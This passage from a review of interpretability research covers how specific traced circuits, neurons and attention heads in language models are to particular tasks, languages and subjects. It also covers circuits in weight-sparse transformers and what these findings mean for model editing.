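Low reuse can occur even when a model handles a task in an orderly way. Many of the arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found respond only to certain numbers. If ten neurons each handled a different tenth of all additions, they would together cover every example, but the task's circuit would contain none of them because none would appear in half of the examples' circuits.

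Li and Subramani repeated their tests on Gemma 2 2B, using sparse autoencoder features as the units. On indirect object identification (IOI), removing the 256 features shared by at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. But removing each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, so the probability shrank by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example. The IOI circuit may therefore have left out the computation it was supposed to capture.

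SAE features didn't otherwise solve the problem. Their mean reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model and at least 91% for heads and blocks. Their average specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy, almost the same as the 29.7% for neurons. Their main advantage was that the circuits needed only about a tenth as many units.

### The effect of counting a whole block as one unit

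A feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks that use different neurons in the same block will still share that block. This helps explain the low specificity, most clearly in Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads and 26 blocks. The top 10% of these units is 24, and under EAP-IG the addition circuit consisted of 24 blocks and no heads. Removing it meant switching off all but two of the model's blocks, which would ruin almost any task. Every other task's circuit in this model contained at least 19 blocks, so any two circuits had to share at least 12.

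Li and Subramani also compared each circuit with a random set of the same number of heads and blocks from the rest of the model. No such set exists in this case, because only two blocks are outside the circuit.

The neuron circuits in the same model averaged 2,242 neurons, or 0.9% of the total. The two kinds of circuit therefore differ greatly in how much of the model their removal destroys, as well as in the size of their units. Other results suggest that the amount removed affects specificity. When the researchers built neuron circuits from the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%, the specificity gaps fell to 18.1 and 14.8 points. When they used only the top 1% of heads and blocks, the addition circuit was specific in most models.

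Blocks are less dominant in the circuits found by relevance patching, and heads usually made up more than half of these circuits in the Llama and Qwen models. The specificity gaps in those models were still close to zero, between −1.0 and 1.1 points, and the average of 5.4 came entirely from the two Gemma models. However, removing a circuit found by relevance patching reduced accuracy, as a share of the model's original accuracy, by an average of only 11 percentage points more than removing a random set of the same make-up. If random removals do nearly as much harm, we can't learn much about any one task from the gap.

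Heads seem to differ more between tasks than blocks do. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 14 of the model's 28 blocks but only three of its 672 heads. One of the three heads gives 76% of its attention to the beginning-of-text token, which often means that a head is idle. Another, L15H18, attends to the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in IOI. Like an induction head, it may have a single function that is useful for many tasks, in this case finding the words that matter.

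Much of the overlap therefore comes from counting each block as a single unit, but it is unclear how specific the heads would look if the blocks were left out. Researchers could test this by tracing circuits made only of heads and removing the same share of the model each time.

The two scoring methods also often produce different circuits for the same task. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index (shared units divided by all units in either circuit). For the same task, the EAP-IG circuit and the relevance-patching circuit overlapped by an average of 0.23 when the units were heads and blocks, and 0.16 when they were neurons. Under EAP-IG, the circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method changed a circuit of heads and blocks more than changing the task did. Merullo and colleagues' result is 0.78 on the same scale, but they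 counted only heads, so blocks can't have inflated it.

Li and Subramani also question whether low specificity is a defect. Training may favour operations that serve many purposes, such as retrieving a word from the prompt, and these operations could help a model handle unfamiliar tasks. If so, the units that all tasks share would be worth studying for their own sake.

Shared units are still a problem for model editing, because changing the weights of a feed-forward block to edit a fact may affect every other behaviour that uses those weights. Li and Subramani think their results apply less to methods that change directions in activation space. Editing single neurons should do less harm to other tasks, but neuron circuits vary so much between examples that an edit which works on the examples tested may fail on others.

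### Neurons for languages and neurons for subjects

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, looked for groups of neurons whose removal would harm performance in one domain and spare the others. They studied three chat models with 939,008 neurons in total, using two sets of four domains. One set was English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. The other was academic subjects: quantitative, biomedical, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science.

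They measured each neuron's selectivity for a domain $d$ by its share of activation,

$$\sigma_d = \frac{M_d}{\sum_{d'} M_{d'}},$$

where $M_d$ is the neuron's average absolute activation on text from that domain. A neuron that is equally active on all four domains has a share of 0.25 for each. For the subjects, no neuron in any model had a share above 0.60, and 99% of neurons had shares below 0.39. For the languages and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons exceeded 0.60.

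For each domain, the researchers then set the 2% of neurons with the highest shares to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing a random 2%. For languages and code, they measured damage as the increase in loss per token. They also tested the models on 150 problems from GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems in English. All figures in the table are differences from zeroing a random 2%.

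| Model | Rise in loss, same domain | Rise in loss, other domains | GSM8K accuracy without code neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.82 | −0.01 | −17.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.19 | −0.06 | −24.0 points |
| Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 0.01 | −16.0 points |

The largest effect was in Mistral-7B, where removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58. The probability of the correct token therefore fell by a factor of roughly 5,300 (geometric mean). The loss on English rose by only 0.013.

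These groups pass the removal test far more clearly than anything in Li and Subramani's study, but most of their members are not very selective. As with the six neurons for "an", a group can be much more specific than its members. The four groups hardly overlap, so together they make up about 8% of a model's neurons. At most 1.14% of neurons had a share above 0.60, so no more than about one in seven of the removed neurons can have had a share that high.

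The subjects were harder to separate. Removing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy on that subject by an average of 0.12 to 0.18 beyond the random baseline, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 on the other subjects. Armstrong and colleagues describe these results as flat, although the damage was about 1.6 to 2.4 times as large on the subject itself. A linear classifier could still identify the subject from the models' activations with more than 85% accuracy. The models therefore represent the subject, but apparently not in neurons that can be removed without harming other subjects. They may represent it in subspaces that span many neurons, as in the networks Saha and colleagues studied.

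Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to training data. They argue that English and Chinese text have few tokens in common, so learning Chinese mostly changes weights that English doesn't use. Questions about biology and physics share much of their vocabulary and grammar, so a model learns both subjects with the same weights. This explanation is plausible, but the study compared finished models and didn't vary the training data. It also tested languages with text prediction and subjects with multiple-choice questions, which may account for part of the contrast.

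The language neurons may also be specialised more for writing a language than for understanding it, because the Spanish and Chinese ones are concentrated in the final layers, close to the output. Asking the model questions in Chinese that it has to answer in English could test this.

The mathematics results show that separability depends on which tasks researchers test. On the four kinds of text, the code neurons looked almost perfectly separable, but removing them also seriously damaged mathematical reasoning in English. In Llama, removing the English neurons lowered the GSM8K score by 13.3 points, and removing the Chinese neurons lowered it by 10.0. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the effect of removing the Chinese neurons reflects how much Chinese mathematics was in each model's training data. But removing them from Qwen lowered the score by only 1.3 points, although Qwen comes from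 the Chinese company Alibaba and was probably trained on more Chinese mathematics than Llama.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that editing selected neurons is feasible for languages but not for subjects. A developer could remove most of a model's ability to produce Chinese with little effect on English text, but would find no comparable set of neurons for biology. Even for a language, the developer would have to check seemingly unrelated abilities, such as mathematics.

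Earlier studies disagreed about language neurons. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Tang and colleagues (2024) chose neurons by how often they were active in each language, and found that switching off a language's neurons harmed the model's performance in that language. Le and Li (2026) then reported that neurons chosen this way had almost no language-specific effect, and got better results by choosing neurons for their relevance to the output. Armstrong and colleagues also chose neurons by activation but found very large effects, so the disagreement may come from how many neurons each study removed or how it measured the damage.

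The evidence for language-specific attention heads is weaker. Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, removed heads one at a time from the last 12 layers of Aya-23 8B, a model trained on 23 languages. Each of the 384 reduced models answered the same 500 questions in English and Hindi, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the answers. Removing some heads changed accuracy only in English, some only in Hindi, some in both languages, and some in neither.

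With 768 comparisons, about 38 would be significant at the 5% level even if no head mattered. Some answers also change easily. On one English question, removing any one of eight heads changed the answer from "insoluble uranium compounds" to "soluble uranium compounds". Naufil hopes developers could make a model smaller by removing the heads for languages they don't need. They would first need to show that the same heads matter for the same language on new questions, and that removing many together does no more harm than removing one.

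### Training models with few weights

To make circuits easier to separate, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. This discourages a model from spreading one concept over many units.

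The researchers tested these models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they removed as many units as they could, replacing them with their average activations, while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the units in a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

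The full circuit for closing quotation marks consists of two neurons in the first layer and a later attention head. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the output to choose the matching closing mark.

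These two neurons and the two channels that the head uses have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 could serve other purposes, and Gao and colleagues found that only some of the circuit's units represent a single thing across the training text. A compact circuit is therefore not necessarily specific to its task. Applying Li and Subramani's test would require removing the quotation-mark circuit and measuring the damage to the other 19 tasks.

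Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one square bracket or two. One attention head spreads its attention almost evenly over the text and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. The average is higher in a nested list, and a later head promotes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Wen and colleagues had shown in theory that a transformer can match brackets with evenly spread attention.

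Suppose each opening bracket has a signal of 1 and every other token 0. In a text of 10 tokens, the average signal is 0.1 with one opening bracket and 0.2 with two, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. In a text of 40 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the model would wrongly close just one. Gao and colleagues found that long nested lists cause this mistake in both their sparse model and ordinary models of similar ability. Ordinary models may therefore count brackets in a similar way, although different mechanisms can fail on the same inputs.

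*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. Someone editing the model could then, in principle, change one connection and know what it does. But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. For more complex tasks, these models still spread some concepts over several units that also do other things.

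Gao and colleagues also used a sparse model to edit an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model to imitate the ordinary model layer by layer, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. They gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark, and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make the ordinary model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. Each edit changes a direction in the ordinary model's residual stream, so it doesn't require any single head or neuron to be specific to the task.
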